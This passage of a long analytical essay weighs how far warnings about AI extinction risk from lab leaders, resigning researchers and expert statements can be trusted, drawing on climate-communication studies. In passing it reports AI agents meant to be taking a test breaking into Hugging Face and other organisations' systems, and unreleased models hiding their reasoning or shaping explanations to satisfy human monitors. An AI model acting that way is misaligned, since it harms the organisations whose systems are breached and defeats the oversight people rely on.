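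Amodei then went back to warning. In January 2026 he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, though he also criticised the quasi-religious tone of earlier alarm (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September he called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be taking a test, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer.

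The plan from Anthropic's CEO had three steps. AI companies would take in outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, passes, company computers and direct access to staff. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it made the company look bad. Infobae calls this a serious measure that no other lab had taken, but points out that letting outsiders observe is different from slowing down.

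Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would have evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", but neither man endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

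OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks. Both companies acted after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, so these measures look more like emergency repairs than a policy of going slower.

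The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous models, dropped the commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who investigates AI companies, listed this among nine things Anthropic had done that were hard to reconcile with its warnings. The list also includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and the remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

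Amodei answered him at length, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He treated the computing deals as ordinary business from before his call to slow down, conceded that the company could have handled some of the other items better, and defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed steps that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, including strict biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees that the losses were significant but thinks circumstances forced several of these steps.

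### The charge of hypocrisy

Kampmark (2026) asks in *Counterfeit righteousness* why the people who now warn that AI could extinguish humanity developed it in the first place.

1. A lab leader says that more capable AI could kill a great many people, possibly everyone.
2. Someone who believes that about an activity ought to stop doing it.
3. He hasn't stopped, and his company is among the fastest.
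4. So either he doesn't believe his own warning, or he is doing something he believes to be wrong.

The companies are still building AI, and the dispute is over whether believing it is dangerous creates a duty to stop. Amodei says it doesn't, because others would carry on. In his September essay he argues that staying out would either deprive people of the benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian governments, and that a careful company can lead others to adopt better practices by succeeding commercially. He calls this a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the risk depends heavily on how people build the systems, so the odds are not fixed.

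Amodei's defence works only if the care Anthropic adds to the race outweighs the speed it adds, because even a careful competitor makes a race faster by being good at it. Outsiders can't easily measure either one. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success brings influence over policy. But CA23 thinks the company's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can still control and then use its lead for safety research, and expects that lead to be less than a month.

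The climate experiments suggest that audiences will see Amodei as a hypocrite even though his position can fairly be called consistent. He advises AI companies to slow down together, not to quit, much as a driver might campaign for a fuel tax that everyone pays. On that reading, he would be a hypocrite only if rivals accepted a limit and Anthropic refused it. But in Attari's study, a researcher who broke his own advice on personal energy use lost support even for nuclear power, although a large heating bill doesn't conflict with wanting more reactors.

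Some people accuse lab leaders of hypocrisy because they don't want to hear the warning. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* proposes that people mostly point out inconsistency in others when a message threatens them and they need a reason to dismiss it. That may fit an investor who dislikes talk of slowing down, but it doesn't fit the many critics who want AI companies under much tighter control than Amodei proposes.

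Even if it is fair to call lab leaders hypocrites for building what they warn about, that doesn't change how dangerous AI is. Attari says she would take a smoker's advice to stop smoking if the argument was sound.

### The charge of self-interest

Even a consistent lab leader could be using warnings to sell something. One version of this charge is that the warnings are hype. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and investors and business customers pay for power. On this view, a leader who gains from a warning would give it whether or not it was true, so the warning carries no information. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* makes the milder point that frightening talk helps with fundraising because it implies that only a few companies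 can build AI safely. Anthropic had raised $30 billion that February.

Obsolete replied in late 2024 that if fear helped sell AI, most of the industry would be promoting it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and of their current leaders, only Musk had explicitly said that AI threatens human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has perhaps made more money from the AI boom than anyone, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI grew, the opposite of what the hype theory predicts.

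I̶t̶ would be too quick to treat this as a refutation.

 

Whether a company gains from alarm about AI depends on what it sells. Huang sells chips to everybody and gains if nobody is afraid, while a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals gains if people think carelessness is deadly. Huang's silence shows that alarm isn't good for the whole industry, but not whether it is good for Anthropic. Obsolete's survey is also out of date, since Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed the call for pacing in September 2026.

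The warnings also have real drawbacks for lab leaders. Axios reported that several AI chief executives are privately nervous about a popular movement to ban AI, and it described the same message as a good pitch to investors but frightening to consumers. It isn't obvious whether lab leaders who warn gain more with investors than they lose with consumers.

In the other version, the warning is a way to get favourable regulation, which economists call regulatory capture. A company that already tests and audits its models loses little if the law requires everyone to do so, and its rivals lose more. The company in first place also benefits from a slowdown that preserves its lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He would rather see the Federal Trade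 Commission enforce the law and hold companies liable for harm.

However, AI companies have mostly fought binding rules, which suggests that they don't expect safety law to benefit them. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic's record is more favourable to regulation but harder to interpret. Amodei says that the company played a key role in passing a later California law, SB 53, and argued for a stronger version when that was politically risky. But Calvin's list includes a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden parts of state law and, in his view, made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

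Karpf thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. Even if the charge of regulatory capture is completely right, it counts against Amodei's remedies and does little to weaken his description of the danger, so a listener can believe the warning and still favor different laws.

### Where the comparison with climate scientists fails

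A lab leader's daily work adds to the hazard he warns about, while a climate scientist's flight adds a negligible amount to global warming. A closer parallel would be the head of an oil company who warned about carbon dioxide while opening new fields, but the footprint experiments didn't include such a messenger.

A climate scientist's heating bill is no evidence about physics. It is also weak evidence about what she believes, because one household makes so little difference that she could be terrified and still leave the heating on. A lab leader's decisions reveal more about his beliefs because they are large enough to matter. Karpf reasons this way when he remarks that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". According to Infobae, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion in what would be the largest share offering in history. The inference could still be wrong, because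 someone who truly expects less careful rivals to win if he pauses would also press on hard.

Attari and colleagues thought people might forgive a researcher's flights because the job requires them. That would be a poor excuse for a lab leader, because people object to the job itself.

The experiments on reform are more encouraging for lab leaders, though the comparison has limits. New light bulbs restored a researcher's credibility about as well as solar panels did, which suggests that a modest, visible change such as admitting outside evaluators might help a lab leader a good deal. But the light bulbs reduced what people blamed the researcher for, while evaluators don't by themselves slow any model down. Attari's researcher also only improved, whereas Anthropic publicly pledged to pause and then withdrew the pledge. By the reasoning of Jordan and colleagues, that reversal should be especially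 damaging, because the pledge had already improved the company's reputation. Everyone knows that a lab leader builds AI, but he can still mislead people about how carefully he builds it, and broken promises and escaped agents are likely to hurt his credibility on that point.

### Whether an admission by the maker is still informative

Suspicion about a messenger's motives can remove most of a warning's effect. In the earlier invented example, a disinterested messenger's warning raised a listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to 31%. That messenger warns with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. Suppose the listener thinks a lab leader is equally likely to be that kind of messenger or a salesman who warns every time. The chance that he warns is then 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't, so his warning raises her estimate to only 14%, an increase about four-fifths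 smaller.

Altman's remarks from early 2015 help with this problem because they can't have been advertising for a product that didn't exist. Obsolete suggests that what the founders said then is close to what they really believed, and an employee at one of the companies told the publication that the concern was usually genuine. This is evidence that the founders were sincere, but they could still be wrong. Amodei also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. That hope and his fear depend on the same forecast of how capable AI will become, so a listener who thinks the hope is inflated has some reason to discount the fear.

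Admissions of specific failures are more informative than general alarm. Amodei wrote that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less serious, had happened at Anthropic, partly because of imperfect filtering of faulty training environments. He added that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models. Admitting to bad filtering makes a company look careless, so a salesman would normally leave it out, whereas a warning that the product may be too powerful could come from an advertisement. The admission supports the narrower claim that today's models sometimes misbehave in ways their makers fail to prevent, but it doesn't by itself show that AI could cause extinction.

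Even when a company makes specific admissions, it chooses what to admit. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that hacking incidents involving its models were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and did not show misaligned goals, but later walked that back. An outsider who could inspect the same records would be a better source than either the letter or the essay, which is the best argument for embedded evaluators.

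Karpf doubts that the evaluators would stay outsiders for long. The law places supervisors inside banks and backs them with heavy fines, whereas Anthropic's evaluators would be there by invitation. He has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them will eventually apply to join them, and if the company's funders match the salaries, the evaluators are no longer independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. The right to publish unflattering findings partly answers this objection. It would be a stronger answer if an evaluator published something that made Anthropic cancel a product launch and still kept their position.

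## Scientists and employees who warn against their own field

A lab leader who warns about AI keeps his job and his shares, so a suspicious listener can attribute the warning to salesmanship. That explanation is less plausible when the person warning gives up the job or the shares. Since 2023, a number of AI researchers have resigned in order to warn, and others have warned while still employed. A warning against the speaker's own interest ought to be stronger evidence than a lab leader's essay, but these researchers gave up anything from most of a family's savings to nothing.

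### What each of them gave up

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, reports that he retired from Google at 75 so he could speak more freely. Hinton wrote at the time that he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering how this affected Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. He gave up a salary near the end of a long career, a smaller sacrifice than it would have been for a researcher of 30. The larger sacrifice was to his legacy, since he told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He also kept a financial interest in AI as an investor in Cohere, whose chief executive thinks talk of extinction is "detached from the reality" of what the models can do.

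Demis Hassabis has given up nothing comparable. He still runs Google DeepMind, so his warnings are those of a lab leader, although he also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AI that predicts the structure of proteins.

Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose the most. He worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though by his own account the shares were worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI dropped them and he kept the shares. This outcome hardly weakens the evidence that he was sincere, because he expected to lose the shares when he refused.

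Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving the industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, interviewed him the next day. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left with no shares there, because employees' shares begin to vest after six. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies, he gains from his own warning, though presumably less than he gave up by leaving Anthropic.

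Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and kept his job. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI more capable than any human) and wasn't clearly on track to have one. The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk* adds that he considers the risk from current models low. He risked his standing with his employer, but nothing suggests he has lost it.

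The people who signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 probably risked least. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed by the time Nolan (2026) wrote *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. They included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, and a junior researcher takes little risk by signing what the founders have signed. Their request was also mild. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, but didn't ask anyone to stop. By contrast, when Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI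 and Google DeepMind asked in 2024 for the right to voice concerns without retaliation, several withheld their names.

Employees still have reason to be careful. OpenAI fired three outspoken safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of leaking secrets about its models' design to an outside researcher. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns". The researchers dispute this and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Colleagues who can't tell which account is right will hesitate before speaking, so their silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

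### Why a cost should persuade

People seldom make sacrifices to warn of a danger they don't believe in, so a warning that involves sacrifice is good evidence that the messenger is sincere. Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*, found a similar pattern in a campaign for home solar panels in Connecticut. Volunteers who had bought panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more households than volunteers who hadn't. The volunteers weren't randomly assigned to buy panels, so the buyers may have been more enthusiastic to begin with. But the team's online experiments also supported the idea that people took the purchase as a sign of real belief.

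Someone who buys solar panels also finds out whether they work, whereas a researcher who resigns learns nothing new about the risk of extinction by doing so. Resigning is evidence that the researcher believes the warning, but that belief still needs other support.

Mills calls Coxon a whistleblower, which usually means someone who reveals hidden wrongdoing, but he told her that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expects that it will, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. A historian of the nuclear arms race could make that forecast about as well as someone who trains models. Coxon's inside knowledge counts for more when he describes what the models do. He said, for example, that they know when someone is testing them and think about it.

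Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express fear in private but tone it down for the press. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, agreed about the belief. Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Because these colleagues were in a position to refute Coxon, their agreement is strong evidence that the fear inside Anthropic is genuine.

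It is weaker evidence that the fear is justified. People who already worry about AI are more likely to join Anthropic, which its founders started partly because they were worried. Hubinger was writing about how AI systems might come to deceive their makers in 2019, years before today's models existed. A sceptical listener will suspect him of a knowledge bias, much as readers in the 1978 study suspected the lawyer with the environmental past. Coxon is less open to this suspicion because his job was to make models more capable.

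Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics call these warnings hype too. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested to the BBC that some of the September warnings might reflect marketing pressures before the companies sold shares to the public. But Coxon had just given up his shares in Anthropic. Hubinger's motives are harder to judge, though saying "we have no plan" seems unlikely to impress investors.

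A company's own written warnings are weaker evidence. Warnings fill 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's share prospectus, including one that AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. But companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus because investors may sue over any they leave out.

More than two dozen sources later told Axios about unreleased models at both companies that had hidden how they reached their answers or had given explanations designed to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays the story and adds that Anthropic's shares fell that day below their offering price for the first time. The fall doesn't prove that alarm is bad for business, because it happened in premarket trading, perhaps before anyone had read the article, and one day's price can move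 for many reasons. The anonymous sources also gave up less than Coxon did, and readers can't tell whether they reached their views separately. But they described specific behaviour that an outside evaluator with access to the models could check.

### One resignation in a large workforce

A resignation can be sincere and involve sacrifice but still be weak evidence, because people hear only from those who resign. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any company.

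Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 researchers, and each has a 0.1% chance of resigning publicly over safety even if there is no real danger, since any large group includes a few people who are unusually anxious or badly at odds with their managers. The chance that none of them resigns is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, so at least one resignation is about 99% likely without any danger. With a real danger, it would be practically certain. Because these probabilities are nearly equal, learning only that somebody has resigned should barely change a listener's mind about the danger.

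The number of resignations is more informative. If a real danger tripled each researcher's chance of resigning, to 0.3%, a listener should expect about 15 resignations, compared with about 5 if there were no danger. Seeing 15 would be roughly 650 times more likely with the danger than without it. Seeing exactly 5 would be about 90 times more likely without it, so a listener should become less alarmed after five departures, even dramatic ones.

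Ratios like these are unsuitable for real cases because they are valid only if researchers decide independently and the normal rate of resignations is known. In practice, one resignation can prompt another, and nobody knows the normal rate.

Resignations are hard to count because researchers leave for different reasons. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in 2026 over a Pentagon contract that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He told NDTV that researchers who quit "are saying there's smoke because there's smoke". Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had lost out to "shiny products". David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). All three had serious complaints about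 their employers, but counting them all as witnesses to a risk of extinction would overstate the evidence.

The 1,300 signatures on the July letter are good evidence that support for some kind of brake is common inside the labs. They are weaker evidence that something is wrong, because signing required little sacrifice and people could see which of their colleagues had signed. If 1,300 people had separately resigned, the evidence would be overwhelming.

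The calculation changes when listeners could have named the messenger beforehand. In the illustration, a particular researcher chosen in advance is three times as likely to resign if the danger is real, so that one resignation is meaningful evidence. Hinton comes close to this case. He, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, and anyone looking for expert opinion in 2022 might have started with those three. Hinton and Bengio now warn about the danger, while LeCun disagrees with them. Hardly anyone outside the industry would have thought to ask Coxon before his post spread.

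Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's post in 2024 and about a million in two days for one by Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026. Coxon was less senior than either of them, but Lichtenberg suggests that the public had by then turned against data centres and was ready to hear bad news about AI. He also cites research on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 100 million views don't make Coxon more credible than Sharma.

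Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, report that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and again when chief executives called for a slowdown. Persuasion is harder to measure than attention. Over a longer period, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Insiders were warning throughout those years. Their warnings may have caused the rise among liberals, but they had no visible effect on conservatives, and something else seems at least as likely to have moved the liberals.

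### When scientists take a position

Most of these insiders also say what should be done. Many climate scientists have avoided doing so because they feared the public would stop seeing them as impartial.

For *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed each of 1,235 American adults one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. The statements ranged from a plain report of a finding to an endorsement of a specific policy. His credibility was about equally high in five of the six versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It was lower only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group didn't differ significantly between the versions.

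The experiment can't show why nuclear power was the exception. Participants may have disliked the remedy, or they may have thought that recommending reactors was outside a climate scientist's expertise. If they disliked the remedy, an AI scientist should be able to ask for more caution with little risk, since the September Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73% of Americans put developing AI safely ahead of staying in front of other countries (The Straits Times). If they doubted the scientist's expertise, a computer scientist would do better to recommend tests for models than, for example, a treaty with China.

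Later in 2017, Beall and colleagues followed this up with *Controversy matters*, which had 2,453 participants and covered influenza, marijuana and severe weather as well as climate change. Taking a position raised a scientist's credibility in some versions and lowered it in one. Much depended on the scientist's perceived motives. Scientists gained credibility when they seemed to want to serve the public, and a perceived motive to persuade also played a part. Unlike the fictional scientists in the study, AI researchers often have a salary or shares that suggest another motive, and Americans already trust them less than scientists in general. Taking a position may therefore be riskier for their credibility than the climate results imply, though it should be less risky for a researcher who has just given up their shares.

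Most Germans, Americans and climate scientists also say they welcome advocacy by climate researchers, according to *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy by climate researchers* (Cologna and colleagues, 2021). Like a poll of trust, this measures what people say they approve of. People can approve of scientists who speak up and still think less of one who endorses a policy they oppose.

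Siding with a politician is riskier than supporting a policy. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) told some participants that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted the journal much less and were less willing to get COVID-19 information from it, while Biden supporters' trust barely rose. An AI researcher who campaigns for a candidate could similarly expect to lose trust among the other candidate's supporters.

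These studies measured how credible the scientist seemed. They are weaker evidence about whether an audience comes to believe in a danger or supports a law. In Attari's experiments, the scientist's credibility fell far more than support for the policy did.

### What a Nobel Prize qualifies someone to judge

Hinton had been warning about AI for over a year when he won his Nobel Prize in October 2024 for work on neural networks, and his warning stayed much the same afterwards. The prize made him more credible because more people now recognised him as an expert, but it didn't change what he knew about AI or give them new evidence about it.

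Hinton's work on neural networks is good evidence that he understands the technology, but that is only part of what he warns about. To conclude that AI could cause human extinction, someone has to judge how capable the systems will become, whether engineers will be able to control them, and whether companies and governments would stop in time if engineers couldn't. Hinton's work helps a great deal with the first judgement, somewhat with the second, and not much with the third, which is about institutions.

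Hassabis is in a similar position. His chemistry prize is relevant because he won it for an AI system, a sign that he can tell what such systems will be able to do. NDTV reports that he now expects AI to match human intelligence within two to three years, down from his earlier estimate of three to five. Because he runs a lab, he also sees how companies behave in a race more closely than Hinton did. But a forecast of rapid progress makes his company's products look more valuable, so running the lab, his best source of knowledge, is also a reason to doubt him.

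An expert can foresee technical progress and still misjudge its social effects, as Hinton did with radiology. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software did get much better at reading scans, but hospitals went on hiring radiologists. He also thought that general AI was decades away until he revised his estimate around the time he left Google. Giving up a comfortable view for an alarming one makes him more believable in one respect, but the revision also shows that he can be wrong about timing.

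Turner argues that famous researchers aren't necessarily good forecasters. His example is Andrew Ng, a well-known AI scientist who in 2015 compared worrying about killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The point applies equally to Hinton, and it doesn't imply that ordinary people's guesses are any better. Nobody has a record of successful forecasts about extinction.

### The missing parallel: scientists at oil companies

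The closest climate parallel to an AI researcher is a scientist who works for an oil company, if a lab leader's is the company's head. The experiments on advocacy didn't include such a scientist either.

In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told the company's top managers that the most likely way people were changing the climate was by burning fossil fuels. Exxon's researchers went on to model how much warming to expect, while the company publicly emphasised how uncertain the science was. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the researchers' forecasts with later temperatures and found that 63% to 83% were accurate.

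Exxon's scientists warned inside the company, where they had nothing to sell and no public to impress. Such private warnings are harder to dismiss as marketing than anything a researcher posts on social media. Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private than in the press is therefore one of his more important claims, and internal documents could confirm or refute it. Unlike Exxon's leaders, several leaders of AI companies have described the worst outcome in public, so their companies' documents might be less surprising.

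The comparison with Exxon shouldn't make anyone too confident in AI insiders. Exxon's scientists used physics that outside researchers could check, and their forecasts agreed with those of independent scientists. Nobody has an equally well-tested model of how an AI system might escape human control, and outsiders often can't examine the unreleased models that worry insiders most. An AI company's employees may see the danger first, as Exxon's did, but the public has fewer ways to check whether they are right.

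Resignations can also put direct pressure on AI companies, which compete hard for a small number of skilled people. They would have put little on Exxon, which could pump oil without its climate researchers. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that objections and resignations influence these companies partly because they fear losing staff who conclude that they work for the bad guys. He advocates such pressure, so he has reason to think well of it, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on the public believing the warnings. However, if the most worried researchers leave, those who remain will be less worried on average, and their calm will be weaker evidence that the models are safe.

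## The 2023 extinction statement and the limits of expert agreement

Listeners can dismiss a researcher who warns alone as unusually anxious or wrong, but hundreds of people warning together are harder to dismiss. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a warning signed by hundreds of scientists, executives and other public figures. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

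Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement, but Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, didn't.

The statement is a single sentence of 22 words, with no probability, date or remedy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it alongside someone who puts it at 90%. This probably helped to attract signatures, but it means the signatories may agree on little else. Nobody knows how many experts would have refused to sign, so the list doesn't show what share of the field agrees.

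A consensus message tells people what share of experts agree on a claim. The best-known example is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. Some people who warn about AI already write as if they had an equivalent finding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" in the field that catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intended) is a significant threat. The evidence it cites includes the 2023 statement, remarks by Bengio and three lab leaders, and a survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. This evidence doesn't establish a consensus, because the statement and remarks don't show what share of experts agree, and 38% is a minority.

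### Why some Americans disagreed with the statement

The research organisation Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, then put it to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. In this sample, 31.2% disagreed. Of those, 36% said other problems mattered more, and many named climate change. Another 23.4% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought it wasn't a threat yet. Some 8.8% said people would always control AI, 8.8% pointed to its benefits, and only 2.9% dismissed the fear as science fiction.

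None of these reasons concerns the people who signed. That may only be because the question included no names, but it suggests a limit on what a better messenger could achieve. A respondent can think nuclear war is more urgent without doubting that Hinton understands neural networks.

One respondent wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Moss and Sleegers point out that people who object to the comparison might still support action on AI. They also suggest that talk of extinction may persuade fewer people than talk of severe harm, though their survey didn't test this.

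### How a climate consensus message works

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, proposed that a consensus message works through a chain of small changes.

1. People underestimate how many climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate.
2. They hear that 97% agree, and raise their estimate.
3. With a higher estimate, they become more likely to believe that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and they worry more.
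4. Because they believe and worry more, they support public action more.

The estimate of agreement is called the "gateway" because the message is supposed to change people's other attitudes by changing that estimate. To test this, the researchers questioned 1,104 Americans before and after a message, and compared those who saw some version of the 97% figure with a control group. The average estimate of agreement rose from 67% to 80% across the sample. On scales from 0 to 100, belief in climate change and in its human cause each rose by about 4 points, worry by 4.5, and support for action by 1.7.

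Their statistical model shows how much of the effect remains after each step. For every extra point of perceived agreement, belief that the climate is changing rose by 0.12, belief that humans are the cause by 0.15, and worry by 0.07. The two beliefs also increased worry, bringing the total rise in worry to about 0.10. Each extra point of worry raised support for action by 0.19, and each extra point of either belief raised it by 0.08. Multiplying along each route and adding the results gives about 0.04 points of support for each point of perceived agreement. The message raised perceived agreement by 12.8 points, so it raised support through this chain by roughly half a point out of 100.

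Even that half point may not all be cause and effect. The researchers could randomly assign the message but not the later steps. Participants who raised their estimate of agreement the most may also have been the most willing to change their other answers, perhaps because they guessed what the study was about.

### The critics and the larger tests

Dan Kahan, who studies how people's identities shape their reading of science, questioned whether the 2015 result mattered in practice for public support. Two other teams found that consensus messages had no direct effect on support for climate policy. In *The gateway belief model* (2019), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach describe these objections and reply that a message can have an indirect effect on support even when its overall effect isn't statistically significant. They add that earlier studies may have been too small to detect direct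 effects.

They repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans and hid its purpose by also asking about drunk driving, the Apple Watch and *Star Wars*. This time the message raised support for action directly. Support rose by 0.11 on a seven-point scale among people who saw the message and by 0.03 among those who didn't. The effect is small enough that Kahan's doubt about its practical importance remains reasonable.

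Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested the same message on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. The team included van der Linden. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | United States, 2019 | 27 countries, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.88 | 0.47 |
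| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The effect on support in the 27 countries was so close to zero that the data were slightly more consistent with no effect than with one. The participants were volunteers, and 68% had degrees, so the results may not hold for whole populations.

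In both studies, people on the political right raised their estimates of agreement somewhat more than people on the left, probably because they started lower. This counts against the fear that consensus messages drive conservatives further away.

Većkalov and colleagues also tested a message that more closely resembles a warning about AI. Some participants read both the 97% figure and a statement that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. They were no more worried, and no more supportive of action, than participants who read only the 97% figure. This may be because participants already had a fairly accurate idea of how many experts saw a crisis, or because 88% isn't high enough to persuade. If the second explanation is right, it is a problem for AI researchers, who agree with each other less than climate experts do.

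### What agreement teaches people about the scientists

People who hear that 97% of scientists agree may conclude that the scientists are good at finding the truth, or that they are all biased in the same direction. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed. At each level, participants rated how likely human-caused climate change was, how skilled the scientists were, and how likely the scientists were to state a position regardless of the evidence.

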